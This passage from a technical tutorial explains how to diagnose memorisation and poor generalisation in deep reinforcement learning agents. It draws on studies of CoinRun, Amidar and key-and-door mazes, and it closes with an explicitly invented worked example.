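which is σ²/4 for steps of 0.5 and σ²/76 for steps of 0.05. Longer training does not reduce it.

Beukman and colleagues trained a policy to move 512 different simulated bodies. With large steps it stalled early, even though its gradients and updates stayed large. They reloaded the stalled network and kept each new policy closer to earlier ones. The network began to improve at once, and eventually matched a policy trained with this restriction from the start. When they loosened the restriction on a good policy, its score fell to the level where the first one had stalled. The stalled network could therefore still learn, and its experience was good enough to learn from. Collecting more episodes for each update also helps. Agents in Kinetix kept improving for a trillion steps with over a million copies of the game running in parallel. Keshari's short runs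 used only 16 copies, so noisy updates may have held some of those agents back.

### When only the held-out return is low

A high training return rules out most of these problems, but the held-out levels might be harder. A random agent's return on them gives a first indication. Training a second agent on levels of the same kind as the held-out ones is a better check. If it does well there, the first agent failed because of what it learned, not because the levels are too difficult.

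Adding training levels is the most direct test for memorisation. If the held-out return rises while the total amount of training stays the same, the original agent had seen too few levels. If it doesn't rise, the agent may be relying on a coincidence that also holds on the new levels, such as the coin always being at the far right. It may also need far more levels than the researcher added.

Hiding a suspect part of the image shows more specifically what the agent uses. Hiding it only during testing is risky, because an unfamiliar image can make an agent fail, as other colours did for the agents trained against a black background. It is safer to train one agent with the suspect part hidden and another that sees only that part, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard in Sonic. If the first does better on new levels than an agent that sees the whole screen, the hidden part was harming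 generalisation. If the second does well in training, that part contains enough information to memorise from, though an agent that sees the whole screen might not use it.

The random-reward tests, sticky actions, update rank and validation TD error described earlier cannot distinguish memorisation from other failures, because none of them measures how well the agent plays new levels.

### Put the agent where it would not normally go

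Some environments have only one level, so there are no held-out levels to test on. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the states of such an environment into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent usually reaches. *Off-policy* states are those it could reach by acting differently. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the normal start.

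Researchers often test agents in off-policy states, for example by handing over control in the middle of a human player's game. But the agent may have visited those states while exploring, so an agent that stores a separate value for every state could pass without generalising if it had explored enough. It could not pass in unreachable states, because it would have no stored values for them.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could create unreachable states. In Amidar, the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The rebuilt version let them move the player or an enemy, remove enemies, add a segment, or mark some segments as already walked. A deep Q-network scored well from the usual start. In one example, it scored about a tenth as much when a single segment was already marked as walked, even though this left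 slightly less to do. The worst failures came when segments were marked as walked or the player started elsewhere. The agent then mostly stood still, and some episodes ended before it had completed a single segment.

They also trained new agents in each altered version to see what score was possible. With a moved player these agents earned 90% of the usual score, and with filled segments 77%, so neither change made the game much harder. With enemies removed they earned only 14%, so a low score in that version is weak evidence about the original agent.

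The network's value estimates also revealed the failure. In ordinary play, their errors were small and went in both directions, but in unfamiliar states the estimates were always too high. In the two worst cases, the outputs of the last hidden layer were also unusually far from any produced in training. The network was representing a position nearly identical to a familiar one as new, instead of representing the two alike.

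Starting each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the reward in the altered games. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped, and stopping training early helped slightly. In Procgen, by contrast, wider networks did better on new levels. The agents tested on the altered games had a single level and a fixed starting point, which makes memorising far easier.

Making a game harder can lower any player's score, so the altered Atari games described earlier are mostly easier than the originals. To confirm this, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play a game in both versions. They also measured the score from random play in each version and subtracted it, so that a change in that score would not look like a change in skill. The human check has limits, since people did worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, perhaps because they were tired or because,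 like the agents, they had learned a route.

An agent that fails an easier version of its game has not learned the game as people understand it, but the failure alone does not show why it failed. The agent could have relied on a misleading cue, or the altered screen could have produced features that its later layers had never received.

### Separate what the network detects from what it does

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. They treat an agent as an encoder ρ, which turns the image into features, followed by decision layers π, which choose an action from the features. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return, V*, and the agent's own, and it splits in two:

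$$V^* - V(\rho,\pi) = \underbrace{V^* - \max_{\pi'} V(\rho,\pi')}_{\text{recognition regret}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} V(\rho,\pi') - V(\rho,\pi)}_{\text{decision regret}}$$

Recognition regret is the reward the agent would still lose if the best possible decision layers used its features. Decision regret is the additional reward it loses because its actual decision layers are worse than those.

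In their example, an agent moves between three states and earns a reward in only one of them. Perfect play is worth 4.263. If the encoder outputs a random state 10% of the time, the best decisions can earn only 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the decision layers also output a random action 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, a decision regret of 0.312.

To apply this to generalisation, a researcher needs three scores in the test environment:

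1. the trained agent as it is;
2. the same encoder, with decision layers retrained in the test environment;
3. a whole agent trained in the test environment.

The rise from the first score to the second is the decision part of the loss, and the rise from the second to the third is the recognition part.

Hüyük and colleagues tried this on small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In training, the door was red at the north end of a wall, green in the centre and blue at the south end, so its colour indicated its position. In testing, it was always grey. They filtered the images to control what each agent could learn, and scaled the returns so that the largest possible loss was 1.

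| What the agent could see | Total loss in testing | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position of the door | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Colour only | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Position only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three agents did almost perfectly in training. The one that saw only colours had never learned to find the door, so new decision layers could not help it much. The agent that saw everything had useful features but had learned to treat each combination of colour and position as a separate case. The split varied considerably between runs, especially for that agent.

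The researchers then tried to stop this agent from storing irrelevant details by giving its encoder fewer outputs. The decision part of the loss shrank, but the recognition part grew, because the encoder now kept the colour and dropped the position. The total loss did not improve. Limiting a network's capacity makes it discard information, but not necessarily the irrelevant information.

The method can give misleading results when there are few test levels. An encoder may preserve just enough detail to tell those levels apart, and the new decision layers can then memorise what to do on each one. The recognition regret would then be small even though the features were useless on other levels. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the decision layers on many levels of the test kind and scoring them on other levels of that kind.

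Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments left open whether the agents failed to detect the coin or detected it and ignored it, and the same method could answer this. If retraining only an agent's decision layers on levels with moved coins makes it go to the coin on new levels of the same kind, its encoder must already have been detecting the coin.

### Predict generalisation from the weights

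All these tests require running the agent. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an agent's score on new levels from its weights alone. They trained thousands of small PPO agents, measured each one's score on hundreds of new levels, and trained a separate network to predict that score. One version of this predictor treated all the weights as an image, and another used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight.

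| Predictor | Correlation with the real score, Minigrid mazes | Correlation with the real score, CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Summary statistics | 0.89 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.57 means the predictions account for about a third of the variation between CoinRun agents. The most useful statistics also differed between the two games, so a predictor trained on one may not work on the other.

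The predictor cannot yet diagnose memorisation, because it predicts held-out return rather than the gap between training and held-out return. The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, so those with low scores may have learned little at all. Testing a single agent on new levels also takes much less compute than training thousands of others to build the predictor. The predictor may be more useful during training. When Moulin and colleagues added its predicted score to PPO's objective, agents did better on new levels on average in both games.

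### An invented case from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has trained on 200 levels of a platform game in which reaching a goal earns 10 points and anything else earns nothing. It averages 2.4 on training levels and 2.3 on held-out ones. Its gap is only 0.1, but random play scores 2.1 and 2.0 on the same levels, and a blind agent scores 3.0. The agent has learned almost nothing. These are the tests that follow, all scored by the original reward:

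| Test | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy demonstrations | 8.8 on training levels | The network is large enough and can see what it needs |
| Fit new targets | Error of 0.30, compared with 0.08 for a fresh network | The network has lost some of its ability to learn |
| Start again with a fresh network | 2.5 on training levels | Restoring that ability is not enough |
| Start again and also reward progress towards the goal | 9.1 on training levels, 4.2 on held-out levels | The sparse reward was the main obstacle, and the agent now memorises |
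| Use 2,000 levels, with the same total training | 8.7 on training levels, 7.9 on held-out levels | Most of the memorisation came from having too few levels |
| Move the goal, which has always been at the far right | 3.1, with random play at 1.9 | The agent has mostly learned to go right |

The agent improved on both sets of levels as the gap grew from 0.1 to 4.9. Without the random floor, the researcher might have taken the first gap as a success and the later one as a setback.

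To find out why the agent misses the moved goal, the researcher freezes its encoder and retrains the decision layers on levels with moved goals. On new levels of this kind, its score rises from 3.1 to 7.7, while an agent trained entirely on such levels scores 8.2. Of the 5.1 points lost, 4.6 are decision regret and 0.5 are recognition regret. The network can already detect the goal, so a different encoder would improve the score little. The agent needs training levels where going right does not lead to the goal.

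By this point the researcher has used the held-out levels to choose between several versions of the agent, so the score on them may overstate how well the agent generalises. The researcher needs to test the final agent on levels that played no part in the diagnosis, and to measure the random floor again on those levels.
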